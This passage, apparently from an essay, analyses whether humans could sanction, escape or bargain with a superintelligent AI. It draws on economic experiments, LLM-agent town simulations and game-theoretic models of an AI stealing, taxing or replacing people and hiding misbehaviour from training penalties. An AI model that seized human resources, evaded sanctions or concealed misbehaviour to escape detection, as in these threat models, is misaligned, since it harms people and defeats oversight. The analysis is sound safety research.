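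Soares doubts that they could. He places the successful civilization in another branch of reality, following the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which different outcomes of random physical events all occur. If humanity here were 75 coin flips away from succeeding, the branches where it succeeded would be so rare that the survivors could not buy this world a single star even if they spent everything they had. They would also have many other doomed worlds to rescue and would be bidding against other AIs. Matolcsi replies that the branches may have separated decades ago. A few chance events then would have led to different people being born, and some of their civilizations might have done much better. Soares agrees that 75 coin flips starting fifty years ago would very likely be enough for humanity to succeed, but he expects those more distant civilizations to have a great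 many worlds like this one to save.

Another reader objected that the AI, after taking over, could run its own simulations in which young AIs are rewarded for ignoring human wishes. Matolcsi thinks humans would win this contest because the reward takes the most resources, and some people would give up far more than one planet to save the Earth, while an AI that valued every planet equally would not.

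The scheme still depends on people keeping a promise after they have lost any selfish reason to do so. One commenter on Matolcsi's post pointed out that nobody today can bind the people who would have to keep it, and another compared it to a child's vow to spend all his adult money on comic books. Matolcsi thinks an adult might honour the vow if it took only a hundred-millionth of his wealth. If the AI thought there was an even chance of the promise being kept, it would have to put the chance of being in a simulation above one in six for the scheme to work, which is still not very demanding. But when the time came to give away the planets, the people in control of the friendly AI would already be safe, and keeping the promise could not make them any safer.

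## Experiments on weak punishers and on punished AI agents

People who keep a promise to an AI after they are safe, or punish a thief after the zinc has gone, make a sacrifice that no longer benefits them. Game theory predicts that selfish people will do neither. Economists have tested the prediction about punishment since at least the early 1990s by giving volunteers money and letting them spend some of it to reduce the earnings of people who cheat them. More recently, researchers have run similar tests on AI agents.

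None of these experiments involves an offender vastly stronger than humanity. The people in them were mostly students, and the AI agents were programs that the researchers could have switched off. When one person paid to punish another, a computer always deducted the money, so in the zinc game's terms p was 1. The results therefore don't show whether an ASI could escape a penalty. They are better evidence about the punishers, because the officials deciding whether to punish an ASI would still be human.

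### How much harm a punishment does

The usual test is a public-good game. Nikiforakis and Normann (2005), in *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments*, had 120 people play one in groups of four for ten rounds. In each round, every player received 20 units of money and chose how much to put into a common pot. Each unit in the pot paid 0.4 to each of the four players, so contributing a unit earned the group 1.6 but left the contributor 0.6 poorer. Each player ended the round with 32 units if everyone contributed everything, and with 20 if nobody contributed.

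The players then saw what the others had contributed and could pay to reduce one another's incomes. Each unit spent on punishment took 1, 2, 3 or 4 units from the person punished, depending on the group. Players in some groups could not punish at all.

| Loss to the person punished per unit spent | Average contribution (out of 20) | Average earnings per round | Average earnings in rounds 6 to 10 |
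|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment possible | 4.7 | 22.8 | 21.1 |
| 1 | 8.1 | 22.3 | 22.7 |
| 2 | 11.8 | 23.9 | 25.3 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 26.2 | 29.1 |
| 4 | 17.0 | 28.1 | 29.1 |

People contributed more when punishments did more harm. In groups with the weakest punishers, contributions still fell from round to round, and members earned slightly less over the whole game than members of groups that could not punish, because punishing cost both the punisher and the punished money. Groups with a punishment factor of 4 had pulled ahead of those that could not punish by the fourth round, but it took until the seventh round with a factor of 3 and until the last two rounds with a factor of 2. A weak punisher therefore needs a longer interaction to recover the cost of punishing.

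The strong punishers also spent less on punishment. Over the ten rounds, the 24 players with a factor of 4 spent 102 units, and the 24 with a factor of 1 spent 300. The same thing happens in the zinc game when a threat deters theft.

These factors measure harm per unit of k, so a sanction that often fails is like a weak one. If a sanction takes 4 units from the offender when it works but works only one time in four, it takes 1 unit on average. Nikiforakis and Normann did not test uncertain punishments, and people may fear a small chance of a large loss more, or less, than a small loss that is certain. But their results suggest that as p falls, punishment could become a waste of money well before p reaches zero.

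Of the 96 players who could punish, 81 did so at least once, although backward induction implies that nobody in this game should ever punish. The punisher recovers nothing (r is zero), and in the last round there are no later contributions to protect. Even in that round, nine of the 24 players with a factor of 4 punished someone, compared with two of the 24 with a factor of 1. That people punish at a loss makes it more plausible that a government could acquire the reputation for toughness that Kreps and Wilson describe. People may punish less when the punishment barely hurts, though these numbers are small. If so, they would waste less on sanctions against an immune AI than their anger alone might suggest.

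### When the offender can hit back

Players in that experiment never learned who had punished them, so they couldn't take revenge. Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, let players take revenge and found that cooperation broke down. Players who had contributed became less willing to punish those who had not, and groups ended up poorer than they would have been without punishment.

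The first version of the paper, Nikiforakis (2004), describes the experiment in more detail. Of its 84 participants, 60 played a game in which people who had been punished could pay to punish the punisher. In the sessions that reshuffled the groups every round, players contributed an average of 3.1 units out of 20 in the final round, compared with 1.8 when the same people played without punishment. In a control session where punished players could not retaliate, the average was 9.3 units with punishment and 2.8 without. The control had only twelve players, but the earlier experiment on which Nikiforakis based his design had found a larger effect.

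Players in the reshuffled groups punished 136 times out of a possible 1,080, and their targets retaliated about a quarter of the time. More than half of those who retaliated gave back exactly as much punishment as they had received, and about one in eight gave back more.

Suppose the AI in the zinc game retaliated after a quarter of all attempted sanctions, whether or not they succeeded. With R at 50, the humans would lose an average of 12.5 per attempt to retaliation. They would attempt a sanction if p were above 0.28, a modest increase from 0.125 if the AI never retaliated. A similar rate of revenge had a large effect in the laboratory because Nikiforakis's players had much less to gain from punishing. They recovered nothing directly, and if an offender behaved better afterwards, the whole group benefited while the punisher alone risked revenge. A company that an AI had robbed would be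 in much the same position if it had to punish the AI itself, whereas a government can spread the risk over everyone who benefits.

Talking may also help. Andrighetto and colleagues, in *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners*, let players communicate and follow one another's behaviour from round to round. Contributions and earnings were higher whenever players could talk, and the possibility of revenge did not lower cooperation. Deciding in groups does not seem to be enough. Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, found that punishment had only modest effects when punished players could retaliate, whether individuals or teams of three made the decisions.

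### Punishing down a hierarchy and up it

Humans who punished an ASI would be punishing someone stronger than themselves, which animals seldom do. The biologists Clutton-Brock and Parker argued in *Punishment in animal societies* (1995) that we should expect dominant animals to do most of the punishing, and subordinates to be their targets. Bone, Wallace and colleagues explain in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (2015) that a subordinate is unlikely to retaliate, so R is close to zero for a dominant animal. A subordinate that punished a dominant animal could be badly hurt or killed.

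Cleaner fish eat parasites off the skin of larger fish, called clients, but prefer the clients' mucus. A client that loses mucus often swims away. When a male and a female clean the same client, the one that bites gets the mucus, but both lose the client. The male, who is larger, chases the female if she bites, and she behaves better the next time they work together. Females never chase males for biting. People show some of the same caution. Bone and colleagues cite a field study in which both men and women were more likely to confront a woman than a man for dropping litter. People who did not confront litterers most often said they feared retaliation.

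Laboratory groups can cooperate despite unequal power to punish if nobody can take revenge. Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace (2010), in *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*, gave one player in each group of four a more damaging punishment than the other three. Unequal groups cooperated and earned as much as equal groups with the same average power to punish. The strong players punished and earned more than the others, and contributed about as much, although they had less to fear from punishment. This is mildly encouraging for humans, since a few well-equipped enforcers might do as well as many equal ones. But the players did not know who had punished them, so R was zero, and the weak players could still reduce the strong players' earnings.

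Bone and colleagues studied punishment between players of unequal power who could retaliate, with 120 people playing in pairs for 50 rounds. If both players cooperated, each got 1. If only one cheated, the cheat got 3 and the other lost 2. If both cheated, they got nothing. After each round, either player could pay 1 to punish the other, which took 1 from the target if the punisher was weak and 4 if the punisher was strong. Everyone played one game against a partner of equal strength and one against a partner of unequal strength.

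In a single round of the zinc game, cheating a cooperative partner earns 3. A weak player's punishment reduces this to 2, which is still more than the 1 from cooperating, so weak players could not deter cheating even by punishing every time. A strong player's punishment leaves the cheat with −1, which should deter anyone who expects it at least half the time. Strong players who had cooperated punished weak cheats 59 percent of the time and strong cheats 39 percent of the time. Strong players still cooperated with each other in 84 percent of rounds, although a 39 percent chance of punishment should not deter cheating in a single round. Weak players, whom the 59 percent rate should deter, cooperated with strong partners in 77 percent of rounds. Over 50 rounds, cheating also risks losing the partner's cooperation, which may be worth more than avoiding a fine.

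Punishing a cheat did not improve the cheat's behaviour in the next round.

| Cheat | Cooperative partner | Cheat cooperates next if not punished | Cheat cooperates next if punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak or strong | 43% | 35% |
| Strong | Weak | 59% | 61% |
| Strong | Strong | 71% | 22% |

Strong cheats with weak partners come closest to an AI facing human sanctions, and they behaved almost exactly the same whether or not their partners punished them. They also never took revenge, whereas people retaliated against strong punishers slightly more than a fifth of the time. A later experiment, described below, does not support the conclusion that a harmless sanction is at least safe to attempt.

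The table may make punishment look worse than it is, because the players chose whom to punish. If they saved it for partners who were already cheating repeatedly, those partners would probably have gone on cheating anyway. The other player's own conduct clearly mattered. Cheats switched to cooperation 48 percent of the time if the other player had just cooperated, and 10 percent of the time if the other player had cheated too.

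In the second experiment, reported in *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2016), another 120 people chose how long to cooperate, from zero to five seconds. Whoever chose the shorter time got a bonus of 6, and a strong player's punishment took 6 away. Again, being punished had no detectable effect on how long people cooperated in the next round. This time, people retaliated against weak punishers as well as strong ones.

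Strong players in this experiment punished less cooperative partners 41 percent of the time if the partner was weak and 30 percent if the partner was strong. Weak players did so 19 percent of the time against weak partners and 14 percent against strong ones. Both groups punished weak partners more often, which fits the prediction that punishment goes from the strong to the weak. In the 2015 experiment, however, weak players had punished strong cheats more often than weak ones.

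A cheat could also lose money to a punishment and still end up with more than the punisher. If one player chose four seconds and the other chose five, the first got 10 and the second got 4, whereas both would have got 8 if they had each chosen five. After a strong player's punishment, the cheat had 4 and the punisher had 3. That would make a player who wanted as much money as possible regret cheating, but not one who wanted to beat the other player. An AI that cared mainly about staying ahead of humans would be hard to deter for the same reason, even if it hated losing resources.

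In both experiments, people cooperated more when their partner was strong. In 2015, weak players cooperated in 77 percent of rounds with strong partners and 70 percent with weak ones, and in 2016 they chose a median of 3.3 seconds with strong partners and 2.5 with weak ones. Bone and colleagues suggest that the threat of punishment may work even if punishment itself does not. This is plausible, because the people who get punished are those the threat failed to deter, and there is little reason to expect them to respond well when it is carried out. Judging a sanction only by how offenders behave afterward therefore leaves out much of what it might achieve.

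### Whether punishers end up poorer

In *Winners Don't Punish* (2008), Fudenberg, Dreber and colleagues studied how punishers fared in a repeated two-player game in which players could cooperate, cheat or pay to punish. The option to punish increased cooperation but not average earnings. The players who earned most tended not to punish, and those who earned least punished most. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Punishment doesn't earn rewards* (2008), the experiment involved 104 college students from the Boston area, and none of the five highest earners ever punished.

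The comparison does not prove that punishing made people poor, so it supports Thompson less than it seems to. A player whose partners cheat a lot will earn less and also have more reason to punish. The rules also made punishment unusually expensive. *When Punishment Pays* (2013) points out that players had to punish instead of cooperating, whereas in most experiments they first choose whether to cooperate and then whether to punish. With only two players, a victim can also respond to cheating by refusing to cooperate, which hurts nobody else. In a larger group, refusing to cooperate also harms players who did not cheat, so a punishment aimed at one person is more useful.

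The number of rounds also matters. Bone and colleagues cite one experiment in which punishment raised earnings when people played together for a long time, and another in which it lowered earnings even over a long time because the punished could retaliate. Humans might deal with an AI for decades, and the public-good results suggest that this favours punishment. But an interaction between two large parties, such as a state and a single AI that supplies most of its electricity, is closer to the game for pairs.

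### One AI agent that kept offending

In *Guardrails Between Agents*, David Hyland-Wood, Peter Robinson and Rob Ewin put ten AI agents in a simulated town. The agents could work, talk, vote, steal, punch or intimidate one another, and set fire to buildings. They all ran on a version of Grok, xAI's language model, which the researchers picked because Grok agents had been the most violent in an earlier simulation. In the main test of punishment, each run lasted two simulated days. A victim or witness could report a crime from anywhere, and the software penalized the offender as soon as it accepted the report as proven.

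One agent, called Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and committed 233 of the 272 crimes. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. Eight sanctions were not followed by another crime, but seven of those came in the last two hours, when the agent had little time left to offend. Anchor's instructions, which came from the earlier simulation, included an aim to "manufacture productive conflict" by means such as "physical confrontations". Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that an agent acts on its instructions, and that a sanction may not change its behaviour if it doesn't change those instructions.

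Another possible explanation is that agents gained more from crime than they lost to punishment. Agents earned Influence, a score that determined their wages. By the researchers' rough calculation, an offender gained 80 points by intimidating someone and lost 210 if a report was proven. Victims and witnesses reported only about a third of crimes, so the expected penalty was about 69 points even if every report led to a sanction. When proof depended on witnesses, it was about 34. To make intimidation unprofitable, the town would have had to punish at least 38 percent of cases. An agent that weighed gains against losses would have kept offending, just as the AI in the zinc game steals when p is too low.

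The researchers' explanation still looks better for Anchor. When they removed the effects of Influence from some simulations in an earlier set of runs, crime fell in three pairs of runs and rose in the other three. The other nine agents could have gained from crime in the same way but rarely committed any. Neither fact suggests that the agents were calculating their gains. But the experiment does not show what Anchor would have done if it had clearly had nothing to gain from crime, so the experiment is weak evidence that no sanction could have deterred Anchor.

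Raising p may have deterred the agents other than Anchor, which were not seeking conflict. In the main test, some towns relied on witnesses, who could prove only 42 percent of reports, while others kept a signed record of every action, which proved 92 percent. The other agents committed 28 crimes in the towns with witnesses and 11 in the towns with records. But they may just have been responding to their instructions, since the researchers told agents in the towns with records that a reported crime was always proven. The runs also differed greatly from one another, and there were only five of each type.

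Reporting a crime was also risky, since offenders committed 32 crimes against agents who had reported them. But agents that suffered an injustice were not generally vengeful. In a further set of runs, one of three organizations secretly controlled the town's records and had innocent agents punished on 55 false charges. The other organizations' agents attempted five crimes against that organization's agents, compared with six when it was honest. They also kept filing unsuccessful complaints. Retaliation by current AI agents thus seems to depend heavily on the agent, so it would be unwise to estimate R from the average agent's behavior.

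When the software blocked all criminal actions, there were no crimes, though Anchor kept trying. Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that preventing harm works better than punishing it. They helped design the system that prevented the crimes, though they published their plans before each set of runs and reported every result. The agents also had no means of attacking that system, whereas a superintelligence presumably would.

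### Where sanctions on AI agents have worked

Other agents have responded to penalties, as in the toner experiment by Okamoto and colleagues and in *Law in Silico*. *Guardrails Between Agents* also cites Vallinder and Hughes (2024), who had successive generations of agents play a donation game. The option to pay to punish others helped the agents running on one model keep cooperating.

The result may depend on how the model reasons. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) let language models choose whether to join an institution that could punish people who did not contribute to a common pot. Models trained to reason at length often stayed out and contributed little, while some models without that training joined and cooperated. Thompson's AI would probably behave like the reasoning models, because it responds to sanctions and one way to respond is to go where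 they do not apply. An experiment that prevents agents from leaving can therefore make sanctions look more effective than they would be against agents that are free to leave.

Some experiments also tested alternatives to sanctions. Ng and Shen (2026) simulated a marketplace of 18 agents and found that a mediator who guaranteed both sides of each trade did better than either costly sanctions or a court that checked complaints against a public ledger. In *CoopEval* (2026), Tewolde and colleagues found that contracts and mediation sustained far more cooperation than repeated dealings or reputation did. Someone has to enforce a contract, so neither result removes the problem of an AI that is stronger than the enforcer. But the results suggest that a larger fine may not be the best remedy for cheating, even when it would work.

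### Penalties in training

Developers also penalize AI models during training, but this differs from sanctioning them. A training penalty adjusts the model's weights so that it becomes less likely to repeat whatever the penalty detected. This can work even if the model does not foresee the penalty or care about it. A sanction changes what happens to the model without changing the model itself.

A training penalty acts only on the misbehaviour it detects, so it may make a model harder to catch instead of better behaved. This can happen without the model planning to deceive anyone, because training favours whatever escapes the penalty. An AI that understood sanctions could also hide its misbehaviour on purpose. If humans punish only the thefts they see, the AI has a reason to hide its thefts better, and each success lowers p for the next one. Developers who control a model can at least examine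 its work for hidden misbehaviour, but humans trying to punish an escaped AI would have lost that access, along with the ability to retrain it.

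## Leaving, withholding work and trading in advance

An AI that nobody can retrain or penalize may still want things that people produce. In Thompson's later models, people can take their work to a rival AI, produce less after a theft, or produce almost nothing until the AI has paid them. Each response has its own game, based on an idea from an older work of economics.

### Leaving for a rival AI

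Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, asked how a government could find out what its residents want, since people who admit to valuing a park may have to pay more for it. He answered that people show what they want by moving. Parents choose a town that spends heavily on schools, and golfers choose one with a municipal course.

Thompson replaces the towns with rival AIs. The local AI can steal all the zinc, which is worth S to it, or skim some of it, which is worth T. If it ever steals, people move part of their zinc production to a rival's territory and never come back, and the local AI gets only s in each later period. For an AI with discount factor δ, skimming forever is worth T/(1 − δ) and stealing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). The AI therefore skims if

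δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

With S = 10, T = 6 and s = 3, the threshold discount factor is 4/7, or about 0.57. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 values skimming at 60 and stealing at 37. At 0.5, it values skimming at 12 and stealing at 13, so it steals and people leave.

The threat to leave is credible without any commitment device. Once the AI has stolen everything, people expect it to do so again, so they are better off moving to an AI that takes less. But the threat deters the AI only if people can take enough with them. If s were 5 instead of 3, the threshold would rise to 0.8. If s were 6 or more, the AI would gain nothing by restraint, however patient it was.

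Moving works in Tiebout's model only because he assumes that residents can move freely, know what every town offers, have many towns to choose from and live on dividends, so nobody stays for a job. Miners are nearly the opposite case, because the AI wants them for their work and the ore can't move with them. Thompson also gives the AI no option to close the border, though states much weaker than an ASI have closed theirs, as East Germany did with the Berlin Wall. Finally, people need a patient rival to flee to, because any AI below the threshold would steal from them too.

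### A single AI with a lasting stake

People may have nowhere to go, because one AI dominates or because the AIs have made a deal with one another. Thompson addresses this case with an argument from Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). Olson wanted to explain why most people under the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang in 1920s China seemed to prefer him, despite his heavy taxes, to roving bandits who robbed them and left. He argued that a roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, whereas a bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out will collect more over the years if people still have a reason to work. Olson called the settled bandit's stake in the whole economy an "encompassing interest".

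Thompson's dominant AI can trade, steal everything or tax. If it steals everything, people produce less from then on, and the AI's payoff falls to s. The earlier inequality still applies, but T is now the yield of a tax. With the same numbers, the AI taxes people if its discount factor is at least 0.57.

The tax could be very high. Suppose people would produce 100 tonnes of zinc untaxed, and one tonne less for each percentage point of tax. The AI would collect 16 tonnes at a tax of 80 percent. It would collect the most, 25 tonnes, at 50 percent, which would leave people with 25 of the 100 tonnes they could have had. The AI would also spend something on the people it taxes. Olson calculates that a ruler who collects a third of all income will pay for things like public order until the last dollar spent adds only three dollars to national income.

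*The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson, 1996) proves that a ruling majority takes less than an autocrat, because its members also earn a living in the economy they tax. An ASI would earn no wages in the human economy, so it would behave like the autocrat.

Olson compares the settled bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, though ranchers also send cattle to slaughter. Thompson accepts that his AI might enslave people, but argues that it would still give them food, medical care and education if that raised their output, and would avoid torture to the extent that torture lowered it. This incentive would not protect people from cruelty that raised output, or protect those too old or ill to work.

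Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that much of Olson's argument treats the stationary bandit as a kind of profit-maximizer, and offers Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. The objection is weaker when the argument is applied to an AI that wants only paperclips, because such an AI would be closer to a profit-maximizer than any dictator has been.

### How patient the AI would be

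Olson notes that a ruler who cares only about the coming year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would yield in that year. A ruler with no interest in the future is a roving bandit again. Thompson therefore criticizes a proposal to make AI safer by giving it short-sighted goals, so that it has less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. He argues that if such an AI became dominant anyway, it would take everything at once. He is right about that AI, but the proposal is meant to make dominance less likely, so a designer would have to weigh the lower chance of dominance against the harm a short-sighted AI would do if it became dominant.

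A long-lived ASI could still lose power, so it might be less patient than Thompson infers from its lifespan. An AI with a discount factor of 0.95 that saw a 40 percent chance of losing power in each period would behave as if its discount factor were 0.57. Rival AIs could create this risk, so they might make each AI greedier even as they give people somewhere else to go.

Fast growth has a similar effect. Suppose the AI could double its stock of machines every period by investing what it took. A tonne of zinc now would then be worth two tonnes a period later, and the AI would behave as if its discount factor were 0.5, however long it expected to survive. The AI may therefore be most inclined to steal while it is still building up its industry, which could also be when it depends most on human zinc.

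### Making the AI pay first

In Thompson's last game, the AI has no lasting stake in the people it takes from. It has a single chance to take zinc, perhaps because many AIs each have a weak hold on the same people. *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007) studies villagers in a similar position in west central Africa in the second half of the nineteenth century. Caravans of middlemen, typically 70 or 80 people, came from the coast for ivory, beeswax and wild rubber. They were the villagers' only source of guns and sold them few, and after a raid they could be gone before anyone organized a pursuit. A village that kept a stock of rubber to sell gave them a reason to raid it.

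Villagers responded by keeping little in stock and taking payment in advance. The caravan handed over goods such as cloth, tobacco and alcohol, then waited months or even years for the rubber. It could not steal rubber that was still in the forest, or take back the payment once the villagers had used it up, which they soon did. The villagers had reason to deliver because the caravan could plunder what little they had if they didn't. One trader took ten men and ten goats from a chief who had failed to repay him. The arrangement worked because the lender was the stronger side and could collect the debt by force.

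In Thompson's version, people first decide whether to produce a surplus or only enough for themselves. If they produce a surplus, the AI steals it and gets S. If they produce only for subsistence, stealing gets the AI just s, and ignoring them to do something else gets it I. Paying in advance gets it E one period later. The AI therefore pays if δE is at least I, or

δ ≥ I/E.

With E = 4, I = 3 and s = 1, the threshold is 0.75. An AI less patient than this leaves people alone, and they live on what they produce for themselves.

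Leeson's evidence comes from the reports of about 20 European travellers. They seldom mention such credit in the first half of the century and often mention it in the second, when the trade was shifting from slaves to ivory, rubber and wax. His theory predicts this, because villagers could prevent the theft of rubber by leaving it in the forest but had no similar way to avoid being captured as slaves. The timing might have other causes, such as growing demand for goods that took months to gather.

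Credit gave less protection to villages whose wealth consisted of slaves and livestock, and impatient caravans plundered these villages. The villages recovered some of their losses by demanding tribute from caravans that wanted to trade. They could demand it even from stronger visitors because a chief could refuse to provide guides or keep the only canoe on his side of the river.

Most of what humanity owns, including cities, farmland and working mines, is exposed to seizure, as livestock is and uncollected rubber is not. An AI that no government could stop might also threaten people until they dug the zinc, and Thompson's credit game leaves out forced labour. Leeson found that credit did little to restrain traders who wanted slaves, which suggests that it may do little to restrain an AI that could force people to work.

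### Whether withholding is a sanction

Thompson writes that people who cannot sanction the AI after a theft can still "punish the ASI ex ante" by withholding future output. This seems to conflict with his claim that sanctioning such an AI is never rational.

Leaving after a theft fits the definition of a sanction. It cuts the AI's payoff from 6 to 3 in every later period, it happens only if the AI steals, and a patient AI refrains from stealing to avoid it. So the AI is immune only to sanctions that try to take away something it already has. A boycott or a strike can still hurt it, because it can't avoid losing the zinc that humans don't mine. The claim that sanctions are never rational is true only if boycotts and strikes don't count as sanctions.

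Producing only for subsistence is not a sanction, regardless of what Thompson calls it, because it comes before any offence. It is closer to deterrence by denial, since it leaves nothing worth stealing. The fall in output under a dominant AI is harder to classify. People dig less because they expect to lose whatever they dig. They may not intend to punish anyone, but the AI has as much reason to hold back as if they did.

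Whatever it is called, withholding work is easier to carry out than a fine, because someone who stops digging zinc for a thief saves himself the effort. Carlsmith is more open to withholding rewards than to making threats, so he would probably also object to it less than to a fine.

### Why the bleakest game turns out best

Thompson says that people are worse off in each game than in the one before, but his own payoffs contradict this. Under the dominant AI, people lose part of their zinc in every period. In the credit game, if the AI is patient enough, people get the full gain from honest trade, as much as they would get if sanctions worked.

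The AI's ranking of outcomes also differs between the games. When people can flee or the AI can tax them, Thompson ranks honest trade last for the AI. It would rather steal what remains after people have left or cut back than pay for a full supply, so E must be below 3 in the example. In the credit game, honest trade ranks second and stealing from people at subsistence ranks last. Both rankings are possible, because a half-deserted territory may still hold plenty of zinc, while people who keep no stock have little to steal.

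But it is odd that people can cut production to subsistence in one game and not in the other. Thompson gives people under the dominant AI no choices and describes them as "at the whim of ASI". If they could cut production far enough to reduce s from 3 to 1, the patience threshold for taxing them would fall from 0.57 to 0.44, so a less patient AI would also hold back.

People would still find it hard to make the dominant AI pay for zinc instead of taxing what they mine. A miner may prefer keeping half of what he digs to digging nothing, so people would have to agree to refuse a tax that each of them would rather pay than stop mining. An AI with only one chance to steal cannot offer this bargain, because nobody would believe it would stop at half, so it has to pay in advance.

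The AI might not offer much, however. Leeson points out that a caravan with no competitors could in principle have offered villagers barely more than they got from subsistence. Some villagers did much better, and one traveller complained that people who already had plenty of cloth asked more than he could afford. If the AI had no rivals, it could keep most of the gain from trade.

### An AI that could replace people

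None of these games lets the AI get rid of people and use their land and energy itself. Adding this option changes the effect of patience. Suppose the dominant AI can steal everything for 10, spend 30 on machines that replace the miners, and earn 8 in every later period.

| AI's discount factor | Steal, then take what is left | Tax every period | Steal, then replace people | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
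| 0.5 | 13 | 12 | −12 | Steals |
| 0.9 | 37 | 60 | 52 | Taxes |
| 0.95 | 67 | 120 | 132 | Replaces people |

The most patient AIs replace the miners because they care most about what the robots will earn later. In this example, an AI taxes the miners only if its discount factor is between about 0.57 and 0.93, and this range would narrow as robots became cheaper. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 would tax the miners until replacing them cost less than 22, and would then replace them. If the robots earned less than 6 a period, even the most patient AI would keep the miners.

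### What human labour would be worth

Like Salib and Goldstein, Thompson expects an AI to gain by leaving some work to people, because its computing power might have better uses, such as designing nanomachines. This is David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage.

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Yudkowsky, 2024) illustrates the principle with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia makes both faster than Sylvania does, yet both countries save time by trading. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes all the buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia needs 25 hours and Sylvania needs 45.

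Yudkowsky accepts the arithmetic behind Ricardo's principle but points out that it assumes both countries' workers will go on existing. After cars arrived, horses could be sent to glue factories because their work was not always worth the cost of their hay. The principle also did not mean that Europeans would gain more by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land.

His main example is an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth would reduce the sunlight it collects by about 4.5 parts in ten billion. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault could easily spare but has no reason to give. To trade for the sunlight, people would have to use it to make something the AI valued more than anything the AI could make with the same sunlight.

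The same reasoning implies that an AI would not give up even a very small profit from human work. So even if human labour were a tiny part of the AI's economy, the AI would have reason to keep it as long as people produced more for the AI than it could get from the land and energy that keep them alive. Olson applies the same test to slavery, saying that hunting and gathering tribes had little reason to keep slaves because captives could not produce enough beyond their own needs to make guarding them worthwhile.

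In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Matthew Barnett (2025) explains how human labour could fail this test. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do every job a person can. Running more of it is like adding workers, and each extra worker adds less to output unless the supply of machines, land and energy grows too. AIs can build more machines, and better technology may keep wages up for many years, but land and energy are limited and technology cannot improve forever. In the past, wages could not stay below subsistence because workers starved and labour became scarce. That limit could disappear if AIs needed less energy than people to do the same work.

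In the article, which the research group Epoch AI published, he guesses that wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. Comparative advantage doesn't rule this out, because it means people will have something to sell, but they may earn too little from it to buy food.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more hopeful about wages. In his model, a person's work can be worth as much as the computing power needed to replace it, and total wages end up at least as high as before AGI. If they fell lower, people could do better by withdrawing to a zone without AI and working as they used to. Restrepo grants that this reasoning fails if the zone has to compete with AIs for other scarce resources. It also fails if an AI can take the zone's land, as Thompson's AI could.

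Even if wages hold up, a strike would lose its force. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations per second, and that all the world's AI chips and other computers could together perform about 10²¹. By that measure, the computers match 1,000 to 100,000 people. If computing power reached 10⁵⁴ operations per second, a long-run possibility he also cites, eight billion people would supply less than one part in 10²⁶ of the total. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse today if half of all people stopped working, but that in a world with AGI "we would not be missed". An AI might still pay people for their work, but no more than it would cost to replace them.

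People can live well on low wages if they have other income. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect full automation to make most people much better off even if wages collapse, partly because people earn income from investments. But investors can keep that income only if AIs respect their property. An immune AI could take a pensioner's shares as easily as a miner's zinc. It would also have less reason to hold back, because the pensioner would not produce less afterwards.

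### Whether three things must fail at once

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot enforce their rules, they have nowhere to go, and the AI is short-sighted. For the games he analyses, this is if anything too pessimistic. In the credit game, even a short-sighted AI that nobody can punish or escape does not steal from people living at subsistence, because they have too little to be worth taking.

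Once the AI can replace people, a patient AI may be as dangerous as a short-sighted one. Being able to leave may not help either, because a rival AI with the same machines would have no reason to take refugees in. The two remaining protections therefore work only if living people are worth more to an AI than the resources they use, a condition missing from Thompson's list.

The three failures are also likely to happen together. If they were independent and each had a 30 percent chance, all three would happen less than 3 percent of the time. But an AI strong enough to defeat every sanction is probably strong enough to close its borders, and it may be able to build robots that make people unnecessary. If one advance in ability caused all the failures, the chance of the worst outcome, in which all three happen, could be close to 30 percent.

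Thompson discusses a self-sufficient AI only briefly. He assumes that it would have little reason to steal but might harm people through side effects such as pollution. He suggests that people could bribe it to stop, and that they would be willing to pay more if the harm were worse. But an AI that needed nothing from people would be hard to bribe, and if they did have something it wanted, it could take that and keep polluting.

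Leaving and withholding work affect an AI only while it has a use for people. Sanctions would give people leverage even after their labour had become worthless, if they could cut off the AI's chips or electricity.

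## Deterrence before an AI is too strong to punish

An AI that runs on chips and electricity that humans produce can lose a lot in a fight with people, even if it is almost sure to win. Political scientists have long asked what a weaker party can get from a stronger one by threatening such losses. Goldstein applies their standard tool, James Fearon's 1995 bargaining model of war, to humans and AI.

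### What the power to hurt is worth

In the model, two sides want the same pot of resources. They can agree to divide it, or they can fight, and the winner takes whatever the fighting has not destroyed. If each side has an even chance of winning and a war would destroy a fifth of the pot, fighting is worth 40 percent of the pot to each side on average. Both sides therefore prefer any division that leaves each with more than 40 percent.

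For a more one-sided conflict, let q be the chance that humans would win and c the AI's losses from fighting, as a share of the pot. Fighting is worth 1 − q − c to the AI, so it does better to concede any share smaller than q + c than to fight.

| Chance that humans win (q) | Cost of fighting to the AI (c) | Most the AI would concede |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 15% |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 6% |
| 0 | 0 | Nothing |

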